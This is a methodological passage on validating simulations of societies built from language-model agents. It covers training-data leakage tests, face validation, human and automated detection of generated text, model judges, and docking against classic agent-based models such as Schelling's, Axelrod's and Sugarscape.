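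The results that differ from the literature are the best evidence against simple recall. If the agents were repeating the published finding on minorities, they should have tipped at around 25%, not at 2% or 67%. The standard theory also doesn't predict that a population that has settled on a name will switch to another unprompted. But these mismatches also make the simulation a poor model of human groups.

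How much leakage matters depends on the target system. Ashery and colleagues said they were studying populations of AI agents, not using the models as stand-ins for people. Deployed agents will have been trained on the same papers, so whatever they learned from them is part of the system under study. Leakage is a bigger problem for someone who cites the simulation to support a theory of human conventions, because the agents may have learned their strategies from that theory.

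### Changing the payoffs

Researchers can help distinguish recall from response by changing a familiar game so that it no longer rewards the published result. In the naming game, they can reward mismatches and punish matches. Agents choosing at random from ten letters would then succeed 90% of the time, and agents that still settled on one letter would lose points in every interaction.

In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) built this variant and similar ones for four other experiments, and ran them on 12 open-weight models. The experiments included the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide 100 points and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. Rejection normally leaves both with nothing, yet people often reject low offers. Flint Ashery and colleagues had already suspected leakage in this game,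 because when they informally questioned models in early 2024, most models' answers cited the existing literature as the basis for their choices.

In the altered version, a responder who rejects an offer receives 40 points, so it earns more by rejecting any offer below 40 and accepting any offer above 40. A responder following the usual human pattern would reject offers only up to about 30. Only offers between 30 and 40 can therefore distinguish a model that responds to the new payoffs from one that repeats the human pattern. In the first test, most models never faced an offer in that range, because the same model also made the proposals. Bin Tareaf then gave every responder the same nine offers, ranging from 10 to 50 points.

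R1-Distill, the only one of the 12 models trained specifically for reasoning, was also the only one to set the correct threshold for accepting offers. It rejected offers of 10 to 37 points more than 95% of the time and accepted offers of 40 or more. Qwen3-32B rejected offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, although rejecting them would have earned more points. Qwen3-32B's choices look like recall, because its threshold was close to the human one and it showed no threshold in the ordinary game.

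Other models followed neither the payoffs nor the literature. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer in both versions, even an offer of 10 points when rejecting it would have given it 40. People in the old experiment rejected low offers, so the model wasn't reproducing that result, though a researcher who saw only that it ignored the new payoff might conclude that it was. Summary scores can also make a model seem to respond to the payoff when it doesn't. A responder that rejects every offer makes the right choice on six of the eight offers where the choice matters.

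Bin Tareaf found that agents in the naming game can also agree because copies of one model tend to favor the same names, a third explanation besides recall and negotiation. In the benchmark's first version, all agents saw the ten names in the same order, and they converged very quickly. When each agent received its own ordering, seven of eight models still converged in every run, but they took 1.5 to 2.6 times as long. The eighth converged in only two of three runs. Because most models still agreed after the shuffling, Bin Tareaf attributes the agreement to a shared preference for certain names rather than to the names' position in the list. The agents did negotiate once their lists differed, but they reached agreement at least twice as fast as the coded agents of the classic model.

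### New material and new games

Researchers can also keep the structure of an experiment and change its content. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) did this with several psychology experiments, including Solomon Asch's study of conformity. Asch's subjects judged which of three lines matched a reference line after several actors had given the same wrong answer. The subjects gave the actors' answer about a third of the time. Bose gave language models either this task or an equivalent one with invented strings of symbols. Some prompts named the Asch experiment and others described a routine group task.

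When the prompt didn't name the experiment, the three models almost never conformed. Naming it raised gpt-oss-120B's conformity on the line task from 0% to 83.3%, and the model sometimes stated the correct answer before conforming. Two Llama models stayed close to zero even when the prompt named the experiment.

Some of the conformity disappeared when the content was new. When the prompt named the experiment and added an instruction to be cooperative and value group harmony, Llama 3.3 70B conformed in 46.2% of trials with lines but only 3.8% with invented symbols. This suggests that the model was recalling the familiar version. Under the same conditions, gpt-oss-120B's rate fell only from 96.7% to 85.8%. It may still have been relying on recall, because a model can learn the general script of a conformity experiment and apply it to any content. Bose notes this limitation, and also that the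 symbol task was harder for the Llama models, which makes it difficult to compare results between models.

In *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026) presented games as tables of random payoffs, without names or stories. Qwen3.5-9B, a fairly small model, had answered textbook games perfectly. Given four attempts at each random game, it found near-optimal strategies for 34% of two-by-two tables, 18% of three-by-three tables and 2% of five-by-five tables. Showing it three solved examples reduced its success on the smallest tables to 10%. Its skill at famous games was evidently mostly recall. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) describes a subtler form of recall, in which models seemed to retrieve a depth of strategic reasoning suited to a category of game instead of working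 it out from the specific rules.

A completely new game has no published result for agents to recall, but also no human benchmark. Barrie and Törnberg thought researchers would therefore need a new and correct model of human behavior for comparison. In *General Social Agents*, Manning and Horton (2025) instead recruited people to play the new games. They started from an existing game in which each player requests between 11 and 20 units of money and receives that amount, plus a bonus for requesting exactly one less than the opponent. They wrote prompts that gave agents different depths of strategic reasoning, then chose the mixture of prompts that best fit human choices in that game.

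Months later, the researchers generated 883,320 new games by varying features such as the range of choices, the bonus and the way the money was allocated. They drew 1,500 at random and had 4,500 people play one game each. In the average game, the agents assigned 1.54 times as much probability to people's choices as the same language model did without the special prompts. The agents also outperformed two standard theories, by factors of 1.38 and 1.48.

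Because the 1,500 games were a random sample, the result should hold for the whole set of 883,320. It may not hold for very different games, since the new games resemble the one used to choose the prompts. The study also covers only people's initial choices. It gives good evidence that agents can predict behavior nobody had yet recorded, but a test of a simulated society would also need human groups that play a new game over many rounds.

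### Data from outside the training period

A model that reproduces the result of a known experiment may have memorized it, so repeating the experiment with new materials is a better test. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) repeats a study of how people judge rule violations, using scenarios that were not online before the tested models' training cutoffs.

Researchers can also use events after a model's training cutoff to check whether it is recalling a result. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) tested models on the Middle East conflict that escalated in late February 2026. It gave them only the news available at each of 11 points in time and asked 42 questions that later events could settle. The models reasoned more reliably about economics and logistics than about political maneuvers among many parties. The study tested individual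 models analyzing a war rather than agents simulating one, but researchers could test a simulation the same way.

Telling a model to ignore what it has learned does not reliably work. Li and colleagues cite evidence that models instructed to pretend not to know an outcome behave differently from models that never learned it. Tests based on recent events also expire, because the next generation of models will have been trained on text about those events.

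A more thorough solution is to train a model only on text from before a given date. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) used Talkie, a model with 13 billion parameters trained on English text published before 1930. If the cutoff holds, Talkie's training text cannot include anything about the naming game, Asch's experiments or Schelling's segregation model. If a population of Talkie agents formed conventions, Barrie and Törnberg's explanation would be much weaker.

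Keeping later knowledge out of a model is difficult. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) mentions a model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875 that still writes "Digitized by Google", a phrase it picked up from scans of old books. The data used to train a raw model for conversation can also introduce modern knowledge, so Yakura and colleagues require evidence that the cutoff holds in the finished system. Talkie, which has a 1930 cutoff, is also smaller than current models and loses track of long conversations more easily. If its agents failed to agree on a name, the reason might be that they are less capable, not that they lack modern knowledge.

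A series of models with successive training cutoffs reduces this problem. *DatedGPT* (2026) introduces 12 models of equal size with yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. The 2013 model predates both the human naming-game experiment of 2015 and the later one on committed minorities, though not the original computer models. So far, such series have mainly been used in finance, where the value of leakage can be measured. In a test on stock returns, models trained on the outcome period gained an extra 0.264 percentage points of return for each standard deviation of their signal. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) treats the accuracy of its own dated models as a conservative lower bound on the forecast accuracy that remains without leaked knowledge.

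### Forecasting without a simulation

The easiest test is to ask the same model, in a single prompt, to predict the simulation's outcome. If the forecast is as accurate as the simulation, the interaction between agents has added little to the prediction, and stored knowledge could explain both. A simulation is more informative when it correctly produces a result that the same model could not forecast. In the naming game, it is easy to predict that the agents will converge on a name. It would be much harder to predict that M will beat Q, or how many committed agents it takes to make a group switch names.

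*Bias Cascade* (Zheng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) compares models' forecasts with agent simulations for 30 classic social experiments and eight models. In the forecasting test, a model predicted whether a change in conditions would raise or lower a group outcome. In the simulations, agents acted over several rounds without seeing the study's title or the expected effect. The researchers then compared average outcomes with and without the change. The score is the share of results in the right direction minus the share in the wrong direction, so 0 means as many were wrong as right and 1 means all were right.

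The best model, GLM-5.3, scored 0.847 as a forecaster and 0.453 as a simulator. On average, its forecasts were right for 27.6 of the 30 experiments. Its simulations went in the right direction for 19.8 and the wrong direction for 6.2, and showed no effect for 4. All eight models forecast better than they simulated. The experiments are classics, so leakage may well have helped the forecasts. If it did, much of the leaked knowledge did not carry over into the agents' behavior.

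Zheng and colleagues then put GLM-5.3's own forecast into its agents' prompts. The simulation score rose only to 0.520, a difference that could be due to chance. Historical material about the classic studies didn't help either. This supports Flint Ashery and colleagues' point that a model can have information about a result without using it. An agent told that a penalty will increase contributions to a shared pot still has to decide how much to contribute itself, and the group outcome doesn't determine that amount.

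The gap between forecasting and simulation was widest for experiments on networks and communication, where the eight models averaged 0.596 as forecasters and 0.011 as simulators. In social psychology, the averages were almost equal, at 0.521 and 0.508. Simulations were also less likely to get the direction right for effects that passed through several stages of interaction. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to small differences between human and simulated decisions that build up as agents respond to one another.

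A related control keeps all the agents but stops them from communicating. *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (2026) proposes re-analyzing published simulations with paired runs, with and without communication, mainly because agents that have influenced one another no longer count as independent observations. The same runs would also show how much of a reported group effect appears when the agents never interact.

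## Does it count as evidence that a simulation looks right?

Modelers usually begin by checking face validity, which means asking people who know the real system whether the simulation looks right. A "no" has always been more informative than a "yes", and a "yes" is even less informative with language models because they write plausible text whether or not the simulation represents anyone.

### How experts inspect a rule-based model

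In 2008, Franziska Klügl proposed a validation process for agent-based models that combined face validation with sensitivity analysis, calibration and statistical tests. For face validation, experts watch an animation of the run, judge its output, and look at events from the position of a single agent. An expert on evacuations, for example, might find that the crowd moves realistically and the building empties in a reasonable time, but then follow one pedestrian and see them walk past an open exit.

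In *Immersive Face Validation* (2012), Louloudi and Klügl describe a method for assessing a simulation from an agent's point of view in virtual reality. The modeler first debugs the program and tells the expert what the model covers. The expert then enters the simulated world, either as an observer, whom the agents treat at most as an obstacle, or as a participant they respond to. When an agent behaves oddly, the expert pauses the run and records a comment. After a full run, the expert gives an overall opinion and fills in a questionnaire about the model. If the expert finds faults, the modeler revises the model and they repeat the session. Louloudi and Klügl built a prototype and tried it on an evacuation model and a flocking model, but had not yet tested how well the method works as validation.

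They also decided against letting experts talk to the agents. An agent would have had to understand ordinary language to answer a question such as "Where is the nearest exit?", and they thought this would make the system too complex.

These inspections are good at finding gross errors early. According to Sargent, experts usually know which direction an output should move and often its rough size. They would notice a queue that shrinks when more customers arrive, but they probably couldn't say whether the average wait should be 11 minutes or 13. Sargent also warns that an animation usually covers only a short stretch of time, so some behavior may never appear on screen.

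In *Using Process Mining for Face Validity Assessment in Agent-based Simulation Models*, Bemthuis, Govers and Lazarova-Molnar (2024) cite complaints that expert evaluations are inconsistent and that the experts get too little guidance. They use Schelling's model to demonstrate a partial remedy. The program logs what the agents do, and process-mining software turns the log into a diagram of the sequences of actions. The expert can then examine the diagram as well as watch the agents move.

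Experts can also be wrong about the real system. Smajgl, Ward and Egan (2013), in *Validating Simulations of development outcomes in the Mekong region*, describe stakeholders who saw simulation results that contradicted their expectations. When the discussion turned to the model's mechanisms, the stakeholders readily changed some of their beliefs. Smajgl and colleagues count this as validating some of the results, which seems too generous because a persuasive explanation can change people's minds even if it is false. But the case does show why modelers should examine the mechanism before rejecting a result that surprises an expert.

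A Turing-style test is stricter because experts must tell the model's output from the real system's. A factory manager, for example, might try to sort a shuffled pile of real and simulated daily reports. The success rate from guessing is known, so the modeler can test statistically whether the manager did better than chance. If so, the clues the manager used show what to fix.

### The *Generative Agents* interviews

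Language models made it easy to hold the kind of conversation that Louloudi and Klügl had ruled out. *Generative Agents* (2023) interviewed the characters in its simulated village and asked people to rate the answers. Its aim was believable behavior, an established goal in research on artificial characters, so the evaluation suited its purpose.

Looking for implausible behavior had already helped the researchers design the agents. When they simply told the model the time and asked what a character named Klaus should do, he ate lunch at noon, again at 12:30 and again at 1 p.m. Each decision was plausible by itself, but three lunches in a row were not, so the researchers had the agents plan their days in advance and store the plans in memory.

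For the evaluation, the team wrote five questions in each of five categories: self-knowledge, memory, plans, reactions and reflections. The agents answered them after two simulated days. One hundred participants each watched a replay of a randomly chosen agent's life and could read everything in its memory. They then saw one question from each category and ranked five answers to it from most to least believable.

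One answer came from the complete agent and three from ablated versions, from which the researchers had removed parts to see what each contributed. The first ablated version had no access to its reflections (the general conclusions agents draw from their experiences), the second had no access to reflections or plans, and the third had no access to any stored memories. A crowdworker wrote the fifth answer on the character's behalf. The first two ablated versions drew on memories that the complete agent had accumulated, so the comparison probably understates how much the missing parts matter.

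*LLMs Get a Life*, a summary of the study, explains that the team converted the rankings into scores with TrueSkill, a relative of the Elo ratings used in chess. A condition's score rises when raters place it above other conditions. The scores can show that memory and planning make an agent more believable, but they only compare the five conditions with one another, and there is no threshold above which an agent counts as a valid stand-in for a person.

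The human baseline doesn't provide such a threshold either. The characters were fictional, so the crowdworkers were also guessing what the characters would say, and the researchers did not intend the baseline to show the best people could do. An agent could beat it by writing more carefully than a hurried worker.

Some of the questions tested more than others. Raters could check the answer to "Who is running for mayor?" against the agent's memory, but "Your breakfast is burning! What would you do?" had no such answer, and a language model can respond to it sensibly without any memory of the village.

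### What 35 papers offered as validation

Larooij and Törnberg investigated how researchers validated the simulations that followed. On March 27, 2025, they searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, and found 209 papers. They also looked for more in the reference lists of relevant papers. To qualify, a paper had to use language models to generate the behavior of several interacting agents and explicitly aim to simulate human social behavior. They excluded reviews, papers not in English, work on completing tasks, and software frameworks. Thirty-five papers met these criteria.

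Larooij and Törnberg derived five categories of validation from the papers. Comparison with similar models has two rows in the table because some researchers relied on impressions and others on measurements.

| Kind of validation | What researchers did | Papers using it as a main method | Papers using it as a secondary method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human or model judgment | Asked experts, crowdworkers or language models whether behavior was plausible | 12 | 2 |
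| Known social patterns | Looked for a general resemblance to patterns such as echo chambers | 14 | 6 |
| Similar models, by impression | Described likenesses to an earlier simulation | 1 | 3 |
| Similar models, by measurement | Calculated differences from an earlier simulation | 1 | 2 |
| Human-generated data | Measured differences from real posts, records or experiments | 12 | 4 |
| Internal consistency | Checked the model's own logic and stability | 1 | 3 |

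The counts for main methods add up to more than 35 because some papers had more than one. Larooij and Törnberg call the methods in the first three rows subjective validation. Fifteen of the 35 papers relied on it alone, and 22 used it as their main method.

These counts don't mean that 15 papers relied only on raters, since the largest subjective category is resemblance to known social patterns. In one simulated epidemic, for example, agents stayed home or quarantined, and the researchers noted that people did the same during the COVID-19 pandemic. Leakage is a serious risk in such comparisons because the model's training data probably described the pattern.

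One person classified all the papers, so nobody knows how often a second reader would have disagreed. Larooij and Törnberg consider this a minor problem because they were sorting methods, not interpreting ambiguous data. But whether a comparison is loose or rigorous is a matter of judgment, and reclassifying a few papers would change both counts. The later PIMMUR audit suggests the overall picture is right, since 36% of the studies it covered compared their output with human data, against 16 of the 35 papers here (46%).

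Larooij and Törnberg also asked whether each paper's validation was enough to establish operational validity. They looked for evidence that concerned the mechanism or outcome under study, came from human data or preregistered experiments, and held up over several runs. Even papers with objective measurements rarely met this standard. Some researchers, for instance, wanted to know how agents interact but checked the style of their posts. For a simulation of how a recommendation algorithm affects users, Larooij and Törnberg would rather see evidence of what users share, how they respond to what they see, or whom they connect with.

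Researchers who build on an earlier simulation can also reuse its weak test. One team built a cheaper version of the *Generative Agents* system, printed its answers to interview questions similar to the original ones, and concluded that the changes had not obviously made the agents less believable.

### Why plausible text is weak evidence

As with Schelling's two rules, the strength of the evidence depends on how likely that evidence would be under each explanation. Suppose experts approve 95% of valid simulations and 30% of invalid ones. If a simulation has a 50% chance of being valid, their approval raises that to 76%. But if they approve 90% of invalid simulations, because almost everything the agents write sounds reasonable, approval raises the chance only to 51%. A rejection would still lower the chance to 33%.

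Language-model agents are probably closer to the second case, because their training favors text that sounds human and appeals to readers. A simulated pedestrian that follows coded rules has no such training, so its realistic movement is some evidence for the rules. That evidence is limited, because modelers can also adjust the rules until the animation looks good.

*AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* describes an "illusion of validity", in which researchers trust a simulated mechanism because the transcripts sound human. Many different decision rules can produce equally plausible text. An agent may also describe its motives convincingly and then not act on them when incentives change. Suppose a simulated tenant says she is staying because she can't afford to move. To find out whether she would also stay if a cheaper apartment became available next door, the researcher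 has to run the simulation with that apartment in it.

### Human readers and computational detectors

People are also poor at noticing when text comes from a machine. In *The Collective Turing Test*, Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues (2025) showed participants a Reddit post with two discussions side by side, one real and one generated. In the generated one, GPT-4o or Llama 3 70B had replaced every comment with one of about the same length in the same place in the thread. The models had no personas, only an instruction to behave like Reddit users.

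The 203 participants who passed the attention checks made 1,205 choices and picked the human discussion 61% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. They were right 66% of the time when the other discussion came from GPT-4o and 56% when it came from Llama 3. In an earlier test with GPT-3, the figure was similar, at 59%, but crowdworkers, not Reddit users, wrote the "human" discussions.

Bouleimen and colleagues point out that participants were wrong in 39% of cases, more than the 30% traditionally associated with passing the Turing test. That threshold is lenient for a choice between two options, because guessing would be wrong 50% of the time. The participants did better than guessing, but their judgments were not reliable.

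The team then examined the clues reported by the 58 participants who chose correctly at least 80% of the time. More than four-fifths mentioned style, and about a fifth mentioned a lack of personality or too much agreement among the commenters. These participants may have been lucky rather than especially perceptive. If all 203 participants had a 61% chance of being right on each of six pairs, about 51 would have scored that well. Their clues are still worth following up, particularly too much agreement, which could ruin a simulation of how opinions polarize.

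Software is much better at telling AI-written replies from human ones. In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) had nine open-weight models imitate particular users in one-sentence replies to posts on X, Bluesky and Reddit. They then trained a classifier to distinguish these replies from human ones and tested it on replies it had not seen. When the prompts included a persona, the classifier was right at least 85% of the time for every model on every platform. The best combinations of prompting, further training and selection among 20 candidate replies reduced its accuracy to between 70% and 80%.

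The two studies are not directly comparable, because the participants read whole discussions written by fairly large models and had no practice, while the classifiers were trained on labeled examples and judged single replies, mostly from small models. But model size is unlikely to explain the gap, since the one large model that Pagan and colleagues included did not write more like a human than the small ones. *Next Reply Prediction X Dataset* (2026) also found that generated posts can be plausible individually and still differ from human posts in consistent ways.

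Personas, a common way to make agents more realistic, made the models no harder to detect, and sometimes slightly easier. Adding ten examples of the user's own replies lowered the classifier's accuracy by about 2 to 6 percentage points, and adding relevant earlier posts by the user lowered it by another 2 to 10.

However, making the replies harder to detect also made them less like what the users had said. On Reddit, the median similarity in meaning between the generated and real replies fell from 0.25 to 0.20, on a scale where 1 means identical. When Pagan and colleagues selected candidate replies for similarity instead, the median rose to 0.36, but the replies did not consistently become harder to detect. A researcher who tunes agents only to sound human may therefore make them worse at representing particular people.

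A simulation may still be useful even if a detector can identify its text. After the best prompting, average word length became the strongest clue on all three platforms, but slightly longer words probably don't affect how a rumor spreads. Toxicity also remained an important clue, and a simulation of online conflict has to get toxicity right.

### Language models as judges

Human raters cost money and get tired, so researchers increasingly ask a language model whether agents seem realistic. Larooij and Törnberg found papers that used GPT-4 to rate the coherence and realism of conversations, and one that used it to distinguish generated replies from human ones. However, earlier research had suggested that language models may be unreliable at this.

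The main objection to using a language model as the judge is that the test is circular. If a model has learned a stereotype of farmers as gruff and suspicious of strangers, it will write them that way and then rate them as realistic. A judge model from another developer may have the same stereotype, because it learned from much of the same text. Larooij and Törnberg also cite evidence that language models favor their own output and are poorly calibrated as evaluators.

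In some evaluation tasks, model judges agree with human raters. Larooij and Törnberg take this as a warning about untrained human judgment rather than a reason to trust the models. If neither can recognize a realistic simulation, their agreement isn't evidence of realism. Agreement can also be high because both approve of nearly everything. Two judges who each independently call a random 90% of transcripts believable will agree about 82% of the time.

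Sen, Ahnert and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models*, give such judgments a smaller role. They list a model judge as one way to check whether an agent has taken on its persona. They treat this as a first check of face validity, separate from the validity of the simulation's outcome. In their example, a simulation of a Reddit forum for vegans, a researcher could begin with a "sniff test" that surveys the agents' attitudes to a vegan lifestyle. Failing the test would reveal a problem at once, but passing it would mean little, because a model can answer like a stereotypical vegan without resembling the forum's members, some of whom may have joined to argue.

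Researchers can test a judge before relying on it by giving it unlabeled real transcripts, generated ones, and copies with deliberate faults, such as a character who forgets a quarrel from the day before. A judge that rates all three about equally is only measuring fluency.

### Reading transcripts to find faults

Face validation is still worth doing if the readers are trying to prove the simulation wrong. They should know the target system well and write down in advance what would count against the simulation. For a simulated town meeting, they might list opponents who concede after one exchange, or residents who never mention money.

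The researcher should draw the transcripts at random from many runs, and from both early and late stages. Researchers can estimate how common a fault is from a random sample, but not from a handful of selected conversations. If 5% of conversations contained a fault that the readers would recognize, the chance of finding none in 60 independently drawn conversations would be less than 5%. Conversations from the same run are not independent, so 60 from one run would be much weaker evidence.

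Besides the dialogue, readers also need to see the full prompt, the raw reply and the action that the program recorded, so that they can notice when a parser has turned a refusal into a move. They need any written reasoning too, because it can show that an agent has recognized the experiment, as it did when agents in the social-balance simulation cited Heider's theory. Mixing in real transcripts, where they exist, helps detect readers who find fault with everything.

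Reading individual transcripts is much less likely to reveal a lack of variety. In the uniform crowd from the riot example, every agent waits until 49 or 50 others have joined in. Each could give a sensible reason for waiting, so an expert who interviewed them one by one might find nothing wrong.

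## Does it agree with another model of the same thing?

Researchers can also check a simulation by docking it, which means aligning it with an independently built model of the same process and testing whether the two produce equivalent results. Agreement doesn't prove that either model is correct, but if the results differ, researchers can look for the difference between the models that caused it.

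### Axelrod's culture model and Sugarscape

The standard example is *Aligning Simulation Models* (Axtell, Axelrod and colleagues, 1996). The political scientist Robert Axelrod had built a small model of how neighbors come to share a culture. Robert Axtell and Joshua Epstein had built Sugarscape, a large artificial world in which culture was one of many processes.

In Axelrod's model, each square of a grid holds one agent, which might represent a village. The agent's culture is a list of attributes, such as dress and language, each with one of several possible values. At each step, the program picks an agent, one of its neighbors and one attribute at random. If the two agents have the same value for that attribute, the first agent copies the neighbor's value for an attribute on which they differ. Two villages that share three of five values therefore interact with a probability of 3/5 when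 the program pairs them, and afterwards they share four. Villages with nothing in common never interact. The run ends when every pair of neighbors is either identical or completely different, and the researchers then count the regions of identical villages. The model's most surprising result is that this number first rises and then falls as the grid gets larger.

Sugarscape's agents move in search of sugar, eat, trade, fight, reproduce and catch diseases. They also pass cultural attributes to their neighbors, regardless of how much they have in common. To dock the models, Axtell and Epstein switched off most of this. They put one agent on every square, stopped the agents from moving, gave the world edges (the original wraps around), and replaced its cultural rule with Axelrod's. They worked from a draft of Axelrod's paper instead of his code, and had to meet him to resolve ambiguities. Two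 months later, Axtell noticed that the active agent in Sugarscape still changed its neighbor, whereas in Axelrod's model it changed itself. The difference affects agents at the edge, which have fewer neighbors.

The team deliberately left one difference between the models in place because it seemed small. Sugarscape gives every agent one turn per round, in random order. Axelrod's model draws an agent at random each time, so some agents act repeatedly while others wait. The team made 12 comparisons, nine with different numbers of attributes and values and three with different grid sizes. Eleven showed no statistically significant difference. The exception was the 20-by-20 grid, where Axelrod's model ended with 16.25 regions on average and Sugarscape with 9.23. When Axtell switched Sugarscape to random draws, its average rose to 14.8, and the difference was no longer statistically significant.

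If a program makes 400 random draws from 400 agents, about 37% of the agents get no turn and 26% get at least two. Axtell and colleagues were therefore wrong to assume that most agents would act once per round under either method.

The exercise took Axelrod and Axtell about 60 hours between them. It also let them restore one Sugarscape process at a time and see its effect. With 100 agents fixed in place, both programs ended with about 20 cultures on average. When the agents could move around the landscape, the average was 1.1. Because the fixed versions already agreed, they could attribute the drop to movement with some confidence.

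### Three standards of equivalence

Axtell and colleagues distinguish three standards of agreement between models. Numerical identity means that two models produce exactly the same numbers. Distributional equivalence means that, over many runs, their results have statistically indistinguishable distributions. Relational equivalence means that both models show the same relationships within their results, such as the number of regions rising and then falling as the grid grows. Before Axtell changed the order of turns, the two models failed the distributional standard on the 20-by-20 grid but met the relational one, because both had fewer regions there than on the 10-by-10 grid.

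Language-model simulations can rarely achieve numerical identity because each reply is a random sample, except when the task has one correct answer. In the Schelling model that Blando and colleagues extended, for example, one agent used a language model only to sort its neighbors into similar and different. If the language model sorts every neighbor correctly, a run should match the coded version move for move when both start from the same random seed. The team compared averages instead, which is a much weaker test.

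Distributional equivalence is a reasonable goal when agents apply a known rule and the researcher can run the simulation enough times. When a language model makes the agents' decisions, relational equivalence is often the most one can expect. In *Eco3S* (2026), a simulation framework, language-model residents raised a segregation index from 0.29 to 0.74, on a scale from 0 (evenly mixed groups) to 1 (completely separate groups). Schelling's model also produces a rise in segregation, but so would many other rules that favor similar neighbors.

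Researchers also need to specify which version of a classic model they are docking to. In the program that Blando and colleagues used, for example, an unhappy agent moves to a random empty square, whereas Schelling moved it to the nearest one where it would be content. *The Varieties of Schelling Model Experience* (2025) compares 54 variants of Schelling's rules and finds that they fall into three classes, which segregate under different conditions. Only one class reproduces Schelling's finding that a surprisingly low threshold is enough to produce segregation.

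### Why finding no difference is not enough

Suppose a researcher runs a coded model and its language-model version, and records the percentage of like neighbors at the end of each run. The standard deviation across runs is 8 points for both models. The researcher decides beforehand that a difference of less than 3 points between the averages would not matter.

An ordinary test assumes that the averages are equal and checks whether the data contradict this. An equivalence test assumes that the averages differ by at least 3 points, and the models count as equivalent only if the data contradict that. The researcher calculates a 90% confidence interval for the difference and checks whether all of it lies between −3 and 3.

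| Runs of each model | Observed difference | 90% confidence interval | Ordinary test at the 5% level | Equivalence test with a 3-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 points | −4.4 to 14.4 | No difference found | Equivalence not shown |
| 100 | 5 points | 3.1 to 6.9 | Difference found | Equivalence not shown |
| 1,000 | 1 point | 0.4 to 1.6 | Difference found | Equivalent |

The ordinary test detects no difference with five runs, even though the true difference could be more than 10 points, but with 1,000 runs it detects a difference that the researcher had already decided was too small to matter.

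Axtell and colleagues recognized that their own method gives a researcher who hopes to claim equivalence an incentive to do only a few runs, so they suggested reversing the usual test and stating a margin. In one of their comparisons, with five attributes and ten values, Axelrod's model ended with 3.2 regions on average, and Sugarscape, before the change in the order of turns, ended with 5.3. The difference was not statistically significant, but each average came from only ten runs.

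The comparison by Blando and colleagues has the same weakness. They used statistical model checking, which keeps running a simulation until its estimates reach a precision the researcher sets. The precision they set was too coarse to detect the effect of a single language-model agent, so an agent that misjudged every neighbor would probably have passed too.

### Ten classic models with language-model agents

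Zhang and colleagues made a much broader comparison, covering ten classic models that included Schelling's, Sugarscape, and models of traffic, flocking birds and opinion clustering. They ran each coded version ten times and each language-model version three times, using GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B.

For each classic model, the researchers chose several outcome measures and averaged them over the ten coded runs to get reference values. A run's relative error on a measure is (x − r)/r, where x is the run's value and r is the reference value. The run's consistency score is 1 minus the square root of the average squared relative error, so a perfect match scores 1. The coded models averaged 0.911 rather than 1 because individual runs vary around their mean. DeepSeek-V3 averaged 0.900, GPT-4o 0.898 and Qwen3-235B 0.885.

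The scores don't establish Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that a language model can be a "drop-in replacement" for the coded rule, because the team ran each model only three times and stated no margin for equivalence.

Some of the measures are also easy to match. Agreement was steadiest on Schelling's model, where the score used only the number of satisfied residents at the start and at the end. The random layout sets the starting number before any agent makes a decision. If 10% fewer residents than expected were satisfied at the end, the score would still be about 0.93. Neither measure records how segregated the board is. In the traffic model, two of the three measures are average speed and flow, but flow is speed multiplied by a fixed density, so an error in speed counts twice. The Sugarscape measures are better because the number of survivors, their average wealth and the inequality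 between them all depend on what agents do.

The score also rewards too little variation. A simulation that gave the reference values in every run would score 1 and beat the coded model, although its distribution of results would be wrong. Similarly, in the minority game, where agents try to pick the less popular of two sides, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 outscored the coded model because their runs stayed closer to the average.

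The largest gap between the coded and language-model versions was in the prisoner's dilemma, where fixed strategies play a tournament. Coded runs were almost identical, so any departure from a strategy lowered the agreement score. Agreement was also lower in the flocking model because each agent had to give a direction of flight, and small errors in the angle affected how well the flock lined up. Zhang and colleagues also report lower agreement in the traffic model, where agents have to calculate the gap to the car ahead.

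The opinion model had the lowest scores of all, but we can infer little about the language models from this because they did at least as well as the coded version. The score was based on the number of final opinion clusters, and a tiny change can merge two clusters or split one. In a sample comparison, both versions ended with three clusters, which is relational agreement.

### Applying a rule and making a decision

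Errors in gaps and angles are calculation mistakes. If a prompt tells an agent how to decide, docking tests whether the language model can follow the instruction and whether the software carries out its answer correctly. This is useful verification, but it doesn't show what the agent would do without that instruction, or what a person would do.

*Too Human to Model* illustrates the problem with a model of how an innovation spreads. In the coded version, an agent has one probability of adopting the innovation because of advertising and another that rises with the share of its neighbors who have adopted. A modeler could tell language-model agents to decide by counting the friends who have adopted and checking the price, but then the agents' conversations would be unnecessary and the simulation would amount to a rule-based model.

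In *Multi-Agent Systems Powered by Large Language Models* (2025), Jimenez-Romero, Yegenoglu and Blum had GPT-4o control the ants in a standard foraging model. The first prompt described the task in general terms: find food, mark the path with a scent called pheromone, and follow the smell of the nest home. The ants often failed to follow the scents, sometimes moving away from stronger ones, and the colony never organized its foraging.

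The researchers revised the prompt eight times. They told the ants which scent to follow when carrying food, when to release pheromone and what to do when they smelled nothing. They also had the program report which direction smelled stronger instead of giving the ants scent readings as numbers. In the last revision, an ant could ask for a "random" turn, and ordinary code then chose left or right. By then the ants behaved more like those in the coded model, but the prompt contained most of that model's rules, and the program handled the scent comparisons and random turns. Since the researchers had revised the prompt to get this behavior, the agreement is a result of calibration and not an independent test.

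Their flocking model failed at first for a simpler reason. Some of GPT-4o's directions were numerically close to the coded model's but pointed the opposite way, so the researchers had to specify that 0 degrees meant north and 90 degrees meant east. In *LLM-Powered Swarms* (2025), each simulated bird sends the language model three separate prompts, one for each flocking rule, and code combines the results into the bird's movement.

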